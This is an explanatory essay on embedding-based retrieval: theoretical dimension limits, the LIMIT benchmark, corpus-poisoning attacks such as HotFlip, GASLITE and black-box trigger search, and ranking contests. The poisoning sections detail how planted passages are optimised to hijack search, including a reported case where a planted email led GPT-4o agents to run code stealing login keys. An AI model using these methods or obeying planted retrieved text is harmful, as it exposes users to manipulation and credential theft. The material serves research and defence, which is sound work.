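Even a perfectly trained embedding model is limited by its number of dimensions. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how many dimensions a model needs for every possible set of k documents to be the top k results for some query.

In a small example, four documents, A, B, C and D, have one-number embeddings of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each document's score is its number multiplied by the query's. Any positive query puts C and D on top, and any negative query puts A and B on top. The other four of the six possible pairs can never be the top two. Giving the documents other distinct numbers can change which two pairs are possible, but not how many.

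With two dimensions and cosine similarity, the four documents lie on a circle, and the two nearest to any query are always neighbours, so queries can retrieve only four of the six possible pairs. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) points out that no query can retrieve the diagonal pairs, such as the German spy film and the French war film in the earlier example. In three dimensions, placing the documents at the corners of a tetrahedron makes all six pairs retrievable.

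*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* collects results showing that making every set of up to k documents retrievable from a collection of m takes the smaller of 2k and m − 1 dimensions. For a fixed k, the required number of dimensions therefore stops growing as the collection gets larger, and four dimensions are enough for every pair in a collection of any size.

A construction with polynomials shows how. Number the documents and give document t the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). To retrieve documents 2 and 4, take

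−(t − 2)²(t − 4)²

which is 0 at t = 2 and t = 4 and negative everywhere else. Multiplying it out and dropping the constant gives the query vector (96, −52, 12, −1). With this query, documents 1 to 5 score 55, 64, 63, 64 and 55, so documents 2 and 4 come first. The same recipe works for any other pair.

The difficulty is that documents 2 and 4 score only about 0.000014 higher than document 3 when the vectors are scaled so that none is longer than 1. In larger collections, this gap can become so small that rounding the stored numbers would erase it.

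Weller and colleagues therefore require a gap. Every relevant document must beat every irrelevant one by at least 2γ, with all vectors of length 1. Two queries that return different sets must then disagree about some pair of documents, one scoring the first higher by 2γ and the other scoring the second higher by 2γ. This is possible only if the query vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes in d dimensions shows that there is room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them. Since a collection of n documents has C(n, k) sets of size k,

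d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

With a gap of 0.2 and a million documents, this requires at least 12 dimensions for every pair, 52 for every set of ten, 425 for every set of 100 and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Current models have roughly 400 to 4,000 dimensions, so the theorem rules out little for short result lists. A gap of 0.2 is also a strict requirement, since the first result led the second by less than that in all three searches described earlier. With a gap of 0.02, sets of ten require at least 27 dimensions instead of 52.

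The bound gives only a minimum number of dimensions, and real models may need many more. To estimate how many, Weller and colleagues dropped the language model and adjusted the document and query vectors directly until every pair of documents was retrievable. They managed about 99 documents with 18 dimensions and about 626 with 45. Extending the curve, they estimated that 1,024 dimensions would handle 4 million documents and 4,096 would handle 250 million. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the 45 dimensions behind the largest result here, and they depend on the optimiser as well as the geometry. With five dimensions, the optimiser stopped at about 14 documents, although five are enough in principle to make every pair retrievable in a collection of any size, even with vectors of length 1.

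*Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) proves a harsher limit for a different task, deciding which of two items is closer to a third. Some sets of these comparisons fit perfectly in D dimensions, but below a certain fraction of D, no embedding is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss, regardless of training. This would matter for search if real judgements of relevance needed far more dimensions than current models have.

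### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues turned their theorem into a test called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that an invented person likes. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, and the answer is always exactly two people. The answers all come from the same 46 people, who form 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover almost every pair. A small version of the test contains only those 46 people's documents.

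| System | Recall@2, 46 documents | Recall@100, 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 97.8% | 93.6% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (late interaction) | 83.5% | 54.8% |
| Promptriever | 54.3% | 18.9% |
| Gemini Embedding | 33.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 19.0% | 4.8% |
| Snowflake Arctic L | 19.4% | 3.3% |

The last four systems use one vector per text. A person would find the questions trivial. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, was given all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once and made no mistakes.

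BM25 does well partly because each query repeats the exact word in the document. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version's documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for Qwen3, and ended below those of most embedding models.

LIMIT shows that embedding models fail at an easy task, but it is weak evidence that they fail because they have too few dimensions. In the experiment with freely adjusted vectors, 12 dimensions were enough for all pairs of 46 documents, and the models in the table have at least 1,000. Performance improves with more dimensions, but that alone doesn't show that 4,096 are too few.

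Weller and colleagues also retrained an embedding model on similar questions about other items, but its recall@10 on LIMIT reached only 2.8%. When they trained it on the test questions themselves, even a 32-dimensional version reached 98.4%. They take this as a sign that the task is intrinsically hard, not just unfamiliar to the models. The two results also show that suitable vectors exist and the model can store them, but that it memorised the answers without learning a rule that works for new questions.

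### Telling a bad query vector from a missing one

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested this distinction on 20 datasets, including LIMIT. They kept the document vectors fixed and, for each query, used the known answers to search for a vector that would rank the relevant documents first. They found vectors with at least 95% average recall on every dataset except a collection of COVID-19 research, in which a typical query has 529 relevant documents. This held even when the document vectors came from DistilBERT, a small, old model. The trained query encoders rarely exceeded 50% recall.

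Wikum and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on LIMIT until it answered all the training queries perfectly. It then found only 6.8% of the relevant documents for new queries, although all 46 people had already appeared as answers in training. A late-interaction model with the same kind of training found 99.8%, because it compares individual words and LIMIT requires almost nothing else.

These ceilings are generous because a search that is given the answers can settle on a vector that no sensible encoder would produce, and because it counts even a tiny lead for the right documents as a success, as the polynomial construction does. Wikum and colleagues also prove that for some tasks a small network could produce every right query vector, but a learner with access only to averages over its training data would need an exponential number of steps to find that network. In their example, the right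 documents depend on whether certain pairs of keywords contain an odd or even number of matches. Few real searches work like that, so although the proof shows that such a barrier can exist, it doesn't show that the barrier explains the benchmark results.

Still, the experiment makes training a better explanation than geometry for most failures on ordinary benchmarks. Developers can try to fix those failures by adding negations, synonyms and other failed queries to the training data. This may not work, as the LIMIT experiments show, and it can make the model worse at other tasks. Li and colleagues found that models optimised for difficult reasoning often do worse on other kinds of search.

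Even a perfect query encoder would leave two kinds of failure. First, users may search for so many different combinations of documents that the vectors have too few dimensions to separate them all by a usable margin. Second, a document's vector may have lost the fact that the user is searching for. If two documents have the same vector, they get the same score for every query. Better training can change which facts a vector keeps, but a vector of limited size and precision cannot keep them all. Using more vectors per document, or a reranker that processes the text itself, can recover some of the lost information, provided that the first stage has retrieved the document.

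Testers can apply the method of Wikum and colleagues to a single failed query. If some query vector ranks the relevant documents first by a comfortable margin, the query encoder is at fault, and retraining it might help without any change to the index. If no vector does, the developers have to change how the system represents its documents.

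## Planted passages that rank first for many queries

Corpus poisoning means adding documents to a collection so that they rank high for queries they do not answer. It is a realistic threat wherever strangers can add text, such as Wikipedia, Reddit and most people's email. How serious a method is depends largely on whether the attacker has to know the queries in advance and whether the planted documents would still rank high after reranking.

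### Copying the query

The simplest method is to paste the query into an unrelated passage. Tamber and Lin (2025) tested this in *Illusions of Relevance* using MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with real search queries. They inserted each query one to three times at the start of random passages and recorded how often the altered passage ranked first. In other versions, they replaced the passage with the same number of random words or inserted only the query's key terms.

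| Text at the start, and what follows it | Ranked first, five retrievers | Ranked first, four rerankers |
|---|---|---|
| Query once, random passage | 0.0% to 6.8% | 1.9% to 13.0% |
| Query three times, random passage | 12.0% to 20.4% | 15.7% to 29.3% |
| Query three times, random words | 22.7% to 47.8% | 20.2% to 39.0% |
| Key terms three times, random passage | 4.9% to 9.1% | 13.0% to 19.8% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the retrievers ranked the altered passage against the whole collection, while the rerankers ranked it only against BM25's top 100.

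Adding a single copy of a query to a passage rarely makes a retriever rank that passage first, because the rest of the passage pulls its vector towards another subject. Copied queries worked better among random words than in real prose, probably because random words have no subject. Copies at the start of a passage generally worked better than copies in the middle or at the end, which fits the preference for early sentences that Fayyaz and colleagues found.

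Some evaluators use language models to grade relevance, and Tamber and Lin tested two such models on a scale from 0 to 3. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a 2 or 3 to at most 0.2% of the passages that had the query copied into them. It gave much higher grades when unrelated text was added to a passage that does answer the query. With a random sentence at the start, these relevant passages still got a 3 in 53.2% of cases and at least a 2 in 97.9%. Those grades are defensible, since the answer is still there. But GPT-4o graded the passages almost as highly when the added sentence was hateful, so an attacker could attach a message to a text that deserves its rank.

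Copying works much better when the passage is already related to the query. Adding one copy of the query to passages that started in fifth place moved 54.6% of them to first place with the retriever BGE-large and 71.1% with the reranker MonoT5-large. The form of the query also matters. On SciFact, where the queries are scientific claims, a passage of random words that began with one copy of the query ranked first with BGE-large 85.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% on the web queries. This may be because the model scores a passage that opens by asserting a claim as if it were evidence for that claim.

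The method's main limitation is that the attacker has to know the query. Ben-Tov and Sharif filled a passage with sample queries about one subject, then tested it on other queries about that subject. The passage reached the top ten for 16.4% of these other queries with Contriever, a retriever from 2021, and for none with the other eight models.

### Aiming at the average query

An attacker who wants one passage to serve many queries can try to maximise its average score. Let q₁ to qₙ be the query vectors and p the vector of the passage. Because dot products can be added up term by term,

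(1/n) Σᵢ (qᵢ · p) = [(1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ] · p = q̄ · p

where q̄ is the mean of the query vectors. The individual queries have dropped out, so the attacker has a single target however many queries there are. If p has length 1, the best choice is a vector in the same direction as q̄, and the average score is then ‖q̄‖, the length of the mean.

That length depends on how similar the queries are to each other. Suppose each query vector has length 1 and the average cosine between two different queries is ρ. Then

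‖q̄‖² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (qᵢ · qⱼ) = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) ρ

because n of the n² pairs match a query with itself and score 1. With 100 queries at right angles to each other, ρ is 0 and the best average score is only 0.10. With ρ = 0.5 it is 0.71, and with ρ = 0.8 it is 0.90. As the number of queries grows, the score approaches √ρ, which is larger than ρ itself whenever ρ is between 0 and 1. A passage in the middle of a group of queries is therefore closer to them than they are, on average, to one another.

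A hub is a document whose vector is among the nearest neighbours of very many queries. In a group of related queries, each vector combines a part that the group shares, such as a subject, with a part peculiar to that query. Averaging the vectors mostly cancels the peculiar parts and keeps the shared one, so a document whose vector lies near the mean can be close to many of the queries at once. An ordinary document has peculiarities of its own, which lower its cosine with every query that does not share them.

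However, a passage with a high average similarity to the queries may not rank first for any of them. Suppose six queries have the vector (1, 0), four have (0, 1), and the best real document for each query scores 0.90. The mean query vector is (0.6, 0.4). A passage in that direction has a cosine of 0.83 with the first group and 0.55 with the second, so it doesn't rank first for any query. Two planted passages, one aimed at each group, would together rank first for all ten.

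Attackers sort their sample queries into clusters and write one passage for each. Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that choosing the best possible set of passages is NP-hard, so no known fast method always finds it. They compared several approximations, and k-means did best overall. It starts with one centre for each passage the attacker plans to plant, assigns each query to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its queries, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Each final centre is the target for one passage.

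### HotFlip's estimate

The attacker still has to find a text whose embedding comes close to the target vector. HotFlip, a method from 2018, uses gradients to decide which words to change. Before a network processes a text, it replaces each token (a word or word fragment) with a vector from a fixed table. Write e_t for the vector of the token t now at some position in passage a, and let g be the gradient of sim(q, a), the similarity between query and passage, with respect to that vector. If another token t′ takes the position and the passage becomes a′, then

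sim(q, a′) ≈ sim(q, a) + (e_t′ − e_t) · g

The current similarity and the old token's vector are the same for every possible replacement, so the most promising token in the vocabulary V is

t′ = argmax over v in V of e_v · g

To target several queries at once, the attacker averages their gradients. The attacker can then estimate the effect of every token in the vocabulary with one backward pass through the network and one matrix multiplication, which takes far less compute than trying each token.

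Suppose the gradient is (0.02, −0.01) and the current token has the vector (1, 2), so their dot product is 0. The dot product is 0.05 for a token with the vector (3, 1) and −0.01 for one with the vector (2, 5). HotFlip therefore predicts that replacing the current token with the first would raise the similarity by 0.05, and replacing it with the second would lower it by 0.01.

The estimate treats the similarity as a linear function of the token's vector. That is accurate for tiny changes, but swapping one token for another is a large change. Programs based on HotFlip therefore compute the real similarity for a short list of the candidates with the best estimates, often about 100, and make the best swap only if it raises the similarity.

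### Fifty passages and questions from other fields

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, combined HotFlip with clustering. They started each planted passage as a random 50-token passage from the collection and ran 5,000 rounds of replacement. The simulated attackers had training questions but not the test questions.

Passages optimised for one set of questions can also rank highly for questions from other fields. Zhong and colleagues optimised 50 passages for Natural Questions, the set of Google searches described earlier, and planted them in unrelated collections without having seen any queries from those fields. With Contriever as the retriever, at least one of the 50 appeared in the top 20 for 94.1% of questions about finance and 97.2% of questions from the forum Quora. The rates were lower for a collection of arguments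 (69.6%) and one of scientific papers (76.1%).

Contriever, which learned from unlabelled text rather than from pairs of real questions and answers, was unusually easy to attack. On the test questions from Natural Questions, at least one of 50 planted passages reached the top 20 for 99.4% of questions with Contriever, but for only 18.8% to 34.3% with ANCE and two versions of Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever. It took 500 passages to exceed 50% with every embedding model. When Zhong and colleagues optimised a passage directly against BM25, they got the word "what" repeated fifty times, and passages like this did not change BM25's results.

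None of these tests included a reranker, and most of the planted passages were gibberish, which can push useful results down the list but carries no message. When each passage began with a fixed false claim about the government, ten passages reached the top 20 for 59.6% of Natural Questions queries with Contriever, compared with 98.1% for ten unconstrained passages.

In 2025, Li and colleagues reran the original code and mostly got similar results, with one large exception. For a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, the 2023 paper reported that a single passage reached the top 20 for 0.5% of Natural Questions queries, but the rerun gave 48.4%. Li and colleagues suspect a typing error in the original. If they are right, training on labelled searches protected Contriever much less than the 2023 paper suggested.

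They also used the mean vector to speed up the original program, which computed a gradient for every query in a batch. Replacing the batch with its mean cut the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware. Success was slightly lower against the two Contriever models and equal or better against the others. In a further test, they used no queries and optimised against passages from the collection instead. Planted passages amounting to 0.01% of the collection sometimes made the search results worse.

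### GASLITE

GASLITE, the method of Ben-Tov and Sharif, also aims at the mean of each cluster but searches for the text more effectively. Every planted passage begins with the attacker's message, which stays fixed, and ends with a trigger of 100 tokens, which the program optimises. It changes HotFlip in three ways:

- It averages the gradient over 50 slightly altered copies of the trigger, which makes the estimate less dependent on the exact current text.
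- It changes up to 20 positions for each gradient calculation, trying about 128 tokens at each.
- It rejects any list of tokens that would come out differently once written as text and read back in.

The third change matters because the search system cuts the planted text into tokens itself. If its cuts differ from the attacker's, the model receives an input that the attacker did not optimise. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute most of the earlier program's failures to this. With one of their models, that program's passages ranked first for only 9.8% of known queries. In a test on one retriever and one subject, removing the check on token cuts lowered the share of queries with the passage in the top ten from 84.6% to 74.4%. Removing the averaged gradients lowered it to 71.2%.

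Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine retrievers on MS MARCO. When the attacker knew the exact query, a GASLITE passage ranked first for each of the 50 queries on all nine models. In the more realistic tests, the attacker had half of the known queries on a subject such as vaccines, mortgages or Harry Potter, and success was measured on the other half. In the hardest tests, the attacker had 25,000 mixed queries and tried to get a passage retrieved for any query. The table shows how often at least one planted passage reached the top ten.

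| Model | Score | One subject, 1 passage | One subject, 10 passages | Any subject, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | dot product | 99.9% | 100.0% | 93.6% |
| Contriever-MS | dot product | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| Arctic | cosine | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 | cosine | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| ANCE | dot product | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| mMPNet | dot product | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% |
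| GTR-T5 | cosine | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM | cosine | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| aMPNet | cosine | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% |

With six of the nine models, adding ten passages to a collection of 8.8 million (about 0.0001%) was enough to get a planted passage into the top ten for most queries on a subject. Reaching queries on every subject is much harder, as the formula for ‖q̄‖ predicts, because unrelated queries have little in common. In the subject tests, the attacker had real queries from the same source as the test queries, and the queries included some near-duplicates. When Ben-Tov and Sharif kept only the 30% of test queries least like anything the attacker had seen, the success rate fell from 64% to 57% for iPhones and from 72% to 59% for mortgages, so most of the effect does not depend on near-duplicates.

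In the subject tests with ten passages, GASLITE achieved, with every model, most of the success calculated for ideal passages, whose vectors would point exactly at the centres of their clusters. A better search program than GASLITE would therefore gain little in these tests, and the remaining differences between models must come mainly from where they place queries and documents.

Competition from real documents on the same subject did not prevent the attack. In one experiment, Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and wrote an advertisement boasting that the phone deletes its owner's most important photos. They added 200 passages promoting rival phones to MS MARCO, had a language model write 150 shoppers' questions, and gave the attacker half of the questions. Ten plain copies of the advertisement never reached the top ten for the other half. Ten copies with GASLITE triggers reached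 it for 76.2% of those questions, about as often as passages mentioning the iPhone did, although the collection has more than 100,000 such passages.

The passages can also work in a collection they were not made for. Ben-Tov and Sharif took ten passages optimised for web searches about Harry Potter, inserted them into the text of the novels, and loaded the result into OpenWebUI, a chat program that searches a user's documents. The program split the text in its own way, but the three pieces it retrieved still included a planted message for 65% of 20 new questions. When the message had no trigger, the program retrieved it for 5% of the questions.

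### Why some retrievers are easier targets

Ben-Tov and Sharif link the differences between models to the scoring formula, the spread of the vectors and the variety of the targeted queries.

With a dot product, a passage can also score higher because its vector is longer. One query in their tests is for the name of the film cowboy Hopalong Cassidy's horse. With Contriever-MS, the best real passage scores 1.97, the query scores 2.36 against itself, and the planted passage scores 4.29. Under cosine similarity, no passage could score higher than the query does against itself.

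However, the evidence that dot products make models more vulnerable comes mostly from Contriever and Contriever-MS, two versions of one model. The other two dot-product models, ANCE and mMPNet, fall within the range of the cosine models. ANCE may be an exception because its last step normalises the output, which probably keeps its vectors at nearly the same length. GASLITE raised ANCE's average score for a planted message by only 3%, but raised Contriever's more than sevenfold. It is not known why mMPNet resists long vectors.

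The second factor is anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to crowd into one part of the space, so that even unrelated texts have a high cosine. Crowding raises the scores of real documents as well as planted ones, so it is not obvious that it should help an attacker. A simple model shows how it can. Suppose every query and every real document has a cosine of a with one shared direction. Let c be the cosine between what is left of a query and what is left of its best document once the shared direction is removed. Then the document scores a² + (1 − a²)c, while a planted passage that points exactly along the shared direction scores a. The planted passage ranks higher whenever

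c < a / (1 + a)

The right-hand side grows with a, so the more crowded the space, the more closely a real document has to match the particulars of a query to outrank the hub. The average cosine between a search query and an unrelated toxic statement was 0.685 for E5 and 0.016 for MiniLM. If these are taken as rough values of a², the threshold for c is 0.45 in E5 and 0.11 in MiniLM. The threshold can never exceed 0.5, so a document that matches its query closely will outrank this kind of hub in any model. An attacker who knows the subject can build a stronger hub by including what queries on that subject share.

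The measurements partly fit this account. Four of the five cosine models (E5, GTR-T5, MiniLM and aMPNet) rank in the same order by a query's average cosine with unrelated statements as by the attack's success rate. The fifth, Arctic, has an average of only 0.166 but the highest success rate. This average is also only a proxy for the similarity of queries to one another, which matters most to the attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif present the link as a hypothesis, and comparing a few models that also differ in training data and architecture cannot establish the cause.

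Newer embedding models based on language models were not clearly safer. The smallest Qwen3 embedding model was about as vulnerable as the average of the nine models, and Stella, which has 1.5 billion parameters, was slightly less vulnerable.

### Attacking a model through its interface

HotFlip and GASLITE need the model's weights. Chang, Bao and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, need only the vectors that a commercial embedding service returns to its customers. Their planted text has two fragments. A short trigger, ten tokens long by default, secures retrieval, and the rest carries whatever content the attacker wants delivered. Since the model embeds the two together, the program looks for the trigger x that maximises

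f(x) = cos(E(q), E(x + D))

where E is the embedding model, q the target query and D the content, with x + D meaning one text followed by the other.

The search for the trigger uses the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for searching by random sampling. For each position in the trigger, the program keeps a probability for every token. At first all tokens are equally likely. The program draws a large batch of triggers, has the service embed them, and raises the probabilities of the tokens that occur most often in the best-scoring ones. After many batches, most of the triggers it draws score well.

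Chang and colleagues prove that this method finds a nearly optimal trigger if each token adds a fixed amount to the score, regardless of the other tokens. No real model fits this assumption exactly, but some come close. When they scattered a trigger's tokens at random through the text, the text still reached the top five for 80% to 91% of queries with five of eight models. With OpenAI's model the rate fell to 6%, so token positions clearly matter for that model.

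Chang and colleagues report near-100% retrieval over 11 benchmarks and 8 embedding models, but they did not test every combination. They tested an open model, GTE-ModernBERT, on all 11 benchmarks and compared the 8 models only on a set of finance questions. For each query, they planted one text and counted a success if it reached the top five. On the finance questions, the success rate was 100% for seven models and 90% for OpenAI's. With GTE-ModernBERT, triggers of five to ten tokens succeeded close to 100% of the time on most benchmarks. MS MARCO and a collection of arguments were harder, and triggers of about 15 tokens typically succeeded more than 80% of the time on them.

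Queries were easiest to hijack when the real documents in the collection matched them poorly. The size of the collection made no visible difference. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best real document had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 with the query when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. On NFCorpus, the set of health questions, the average was about 0.64 and the attack never failed.

The attack takes up to 150,000 embeddings for each query, which cost $0.21 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and $0.76 with the most expensive service tested. Covering 1,000 queries separately would cost about $210 with the OpenAI model. These estimates apply only if the attacker knows each query and which embedding model the system uses.

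An attacker who can guess roughly what people will ask may have less need to know the exact wording. In a test with only ten questions on a collection of real business emails, software agents often rephrased the user's question before searching. Triggers made for the original question still brought the planted email into the top five in at least 98% of searches, while an email that copied the question got there only 56% of the time in the worst case. In the most successful test of what can happen after retrieval, a planted email led a team of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o to execute code that stole the user's login keys in 80% of trials.

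### What a reranker might change

The published success rates for optimised passages are for the first stage of search. Chang and colleagues say they did not test rerankers or systems that combine embeddings with keywords.

A planted passage would usually reach the reranker. When ten GASLITE passages were planted on a subject, at least one ranked in the top 100 for nearly every query on that subject, with all nine models, and rerankers are commonly given 100 candidates. It is unclear whether the passage would stay near the top after reranking, because its trigger is designed to give it a certain vector, which a cross-encoder never computes. Gupta and colleagues' meaningless strings, which also imitate a vector, lost much of their effect after reranking.

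Copied queries are different because a cross-encoder can easily detect that the passage contains the query. On SciFact, Tamber and Lin found that a random passage with one copy of a claim at its start ranked first 18.1% of the time with BGE-large and 85.2% with the reranker MonoT5-large. The reranker had fewer competing passages to rank, but even allowing for that, adding it to the system could well make this attack more effective.

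An attacker who knows the query could use both methods in one passage, with an optimised trigger to get through the first stage and a copy of the query to raise the reranker's score. Chang and colleagues combined the two, though only to raise the first-stage score. An attacker who knows only the subject has no query to copy and would need a passage that a reranker scores highly for many questions. Key terms were less effective than whole queries against the rerankers that Tamber and Lin tested, but repeating the terms three times still put 13.0% to 19.8% of random passages first.

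## Contests to beat a similarity score or a ranking

Contests differ from the attacks in the previous section because many people try to beat the same score, and they soon find weaknesses that the organisers had not considered. There appears to be no record of a public contest for adversarial queries against academic search. The closest is a contest to guess hidden text, scored by embedding similarity. In a series of competitions at the Technion, an Israeli university, participants edit documents to make them rank first, and their rivals can respond.

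### Guessing a hidden prompt

LLM Prompt Recovery was a contest on the data-science website Kaggle that ended in April 2024. Google's language model Gemma had rewritten a collection of texts, each with a different prompt, such as an instruction to turn the text into a sea shanty. Entrants received the original and rewritten texts and had to guess the prompts. They had only one worked example (payanotty, 2024, *LLM_Prompt_Recovery*), so they had to make their own training data.

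Each guess scored c³, where c is the cosine similarity between the sentence-T5 embeddings of the guess and the hidden prompt. Yüksel's *Adversarial inputs in embedding spaces* lists the scores of several guesses for the prompt "Convert this text into a sea shanty". The cosines in the table are the cube roots of those scores, assuming the published scores are already cubed, as his discussion implies.

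| Guess | Score | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Transform this text into a sea shanty. | 0.971 | 0.990 |
| Convert this text into a shanty. | 0.901 | 0.966 |
| Convert this text into a song. | 0.638 | 0.861 |
| Make this text better. | 0.621 | 0.853 |
| Convert this text into song lyrics. | 0.609 | 0.848 |
| Improve this text. | 0.604 | 0.846 |
| Convert this text into rap format. | 0.593 | 0.840 |

Cubing the cosine similarity increases the penalty for near misses. Leaving out the word "sea" lowers the cosine by 0.034 but the score by 0.099, and guessing "song" lowers the cosine by 0.139 and the score by 0.362. An entrant who worked out that the text had become a song, but not what kind, scored barely higher than one who wrote "Make this text better".

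Sentence-T5 favours vague guesses because it gives even the worst guess in the table a cosine of 0.84, so a vague guess never loses much. Cubing the cosine doesn't cause this, since it leaves the order of the guesses unchanged. On average, cubing even rewards specific guesses. An entrant with a cosine of 0.99 on half the prompts and 0.75 on the other half would score 0.696, while one with a steady 0.87 would score 0.659.

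### One sentence for every text

Yüksel took a varied pool of prompts and computed each one's average similarity to all the others. General instructions often had higher averages than specific ones. Entrants called a guess with high average similarity a "mean prompt", and it works for the same reason as a planted passage aimed at the mean of many queries. The best-known one, written in awkward English, began "Please improve this text using the writing style" and asked for the same meaning in a different tone.

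This sentence scored 0.63 on the provisional leaderboard when submitted unchanged for every text, according to *Solution Summary*, another entrant's account. The same entrant fine-tuned four language models to guess the prompts. Their joined answers scored 0.64, or 0.66 with the fixed sentence added to the end. In CLIST's *Standings LLM Prompt Recovery*, 0.63 placed 468th and 0.61 placed 1,332nd, so hundreds of entrants finished below the sentence's provisional score.

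Joining several guesses helped even when the guesses contradicted each other. Payanotty suggests that this is because sentence-T5 averages the vectors of all the tokens in a text, so the embedding of two joined guesses is roughly the average of their embeddings. The entrant in 12th place searched for better mean prompts by starting from the word "Rewrite" and adding words that raised the score on a home-made test set. The entrant built this test set to reproduce the leaderboard scores of 40 to 90 mean prompts, so that it would behave like the real one.

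### Nonsense that beats every sentence

A guess can be near the centre of the hidden prompts without being English. Yüksel wrote a program that fills ten positions from left to right, then makes a second pass. At each position, it tries every token in the model's vocabulary and keeps the one with the highest average score against a pool of sample prompts. One result was "Text this PieceICWLISHTION aslucrarea", which on average scored higher than any natural sentence. More elaborate searches improved on this only a little. Yüksel combined the idea with a fine-tuned model and came 11th out of more than 2,000. *Prompt Recovery Challenge*, by another entrant, describes using a genetic algorithm to produce such strings and submitting the same one for every text.

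Payanotty's slides quote the winner's advice, which was to append one particular string to each guess and watch the score rise by up to 0.05. The string begins with disconnected English words, including "something Think A Human", and ends with "lucrarea" (Romanian for "the work") repeated several times without spaces. The slides explain the trick as follows:

1. In the PyTorch version of sentence-T5, a guess scores higher when it contains extra copies of the token that marks the end of a text.
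2. The contest's scorer ran the TensorFlow version, which treats the written form of that token as ordinary characters, so typing it does not work.
3. The winner therefore searched exhaustively for a string with an embedding close to that token's, and found "lucrarea".

The slides do not explain why extra end markers help. One likely reason is that every prompt ends with one. If the model averages over tokens, the end marker contributes to every hidden prompt's embedding, so extra copies in the guess move its embedding towards something that all the hidden prompts share.

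A gain of 0.05 was large in this contest, even though at a score of 0.66 it takes an increase of only about 0.02 in cosine similarity. *Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition* reports that a team that scored 0.657 finished in the top 3.4%, just 0.059 behind the leaders.

The contest mostly measured how well entrants could find the centre of the hidden prompts' embeddings and how closely they had studied the scoring software. Guessing the prompts still helped somewhat, since both the winner and Yüksel added their strings to a model's guesses. But four fine-tuned models on their own scored only 0.01 higher than the fixed sentence.

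Yüksel proposes combining the similarity score with a classifier that detects valid English. This would probably have stopped the "lucrarea" string but not the mean prompts, and he expects entrants would have switched to grammatical strings or to ones that fool the classifier. *Solution Summary* objects to scoring by similarity at all, because quite different prompts can produce the same rewritten text. It proposes perplexity instead, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text.

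The organisers could have used a simpler rule that also dealt with the mean prompts, counting a guess as correct only if it was closer to its own hidden prompt than to any other. A fixed string is closest to just one hidden prompt, so it would have been right once in the contest. Adding the same ending to every guess would also have gained little, because it moves the guess closer to the wrong prompts as well as the right one. The rule is untested and would need an exception for nearly identical hidden prompts. Scoring with several embedding models would also have weakened the winner's string, which depended on a quirk of one model.

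### Editing documents to rank first

In competitions at the Technion, participants write documents and revise them after seeing how they rank. Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022) explain in *Competitive Search* that researchers use such small, controlled competitions because web pages change for many reasons, which makes it extremely hard to isolate the changes that authors make in response to a ranking.

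The first competition, published in 2017, covered 31 queries, with five or six students competing for each. The students received an example of a relevant document and wrote their own. After each round, they saw the ranking and could revise their documents, but they never learned how the ranking function worked.

Contestants tended to copy from documents that had ranked first. Kurland and Tennenholtz explain that past rankings are the only evidence contestants have about a hidden ranking function, and earlier game-theoretic work had found that copying is a sound strategy under that kind of uncertainty. As contestants copy the same winners, their documents become more alike, which researchers call herding.

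Authors will copy a feature of the top-ranked document even when it hurts their own ranking. In some of the competitions in *Driving the Herd* (2021), the organisers planted a document without the query's words and showed it in first place. The students competing knew that search engines generally reward those words, but they began removing them from their own documents. Some of these documents fell in the ranking because the real ranking function did reward the words. Use of the query's words rose again in the last round or two.

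### Three queries at once, with and without AI tools

In *Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations for Multiple Queries*, Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) had 84 students compete for ten rounds. Each of the 30 topics had three queries, and players wrote one document of at most 150 words for all three. The study used two ranking functions: LambdaMART, which learns how to combine features such as word counts and document length, and a BERT network trained to rank passages. It ran two competitions with each function, one that allowed generative AI tools and one that banned them. Each game had five players, of whom two or three were students and most of the rest were bots running on GPT-3.5. The students did not know about the bots, which generally did worse than the students.

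The students earned bonus marks for their ranks alone, but the organisers warned them against keyword stuffing and had five crowd workers judge the quality of every document. When students could use AI tools, 89% of documents were rated valid by at least three of the five workers, and 6% were rated keyword-stuffed by at least three. When students could not use AI tools, the figures were 85% and 9%. More than 93% of the documents were rated relevant by at least four workers. The competitions therefore produced nothing like the gibberish of the automated attacks, perhaps because people who see only rankings cannot find it.

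Students still copied winning documents when there were three queries. Documents were more similar to the previous round's winners than to its losers, and only 847 of the 2,520 student submissions were unique. Students with AI tools wrote more varied documents, but they also relied on the winners. Of the 44 AI prompts they shared with the organisers, 24 included at least one winning document.

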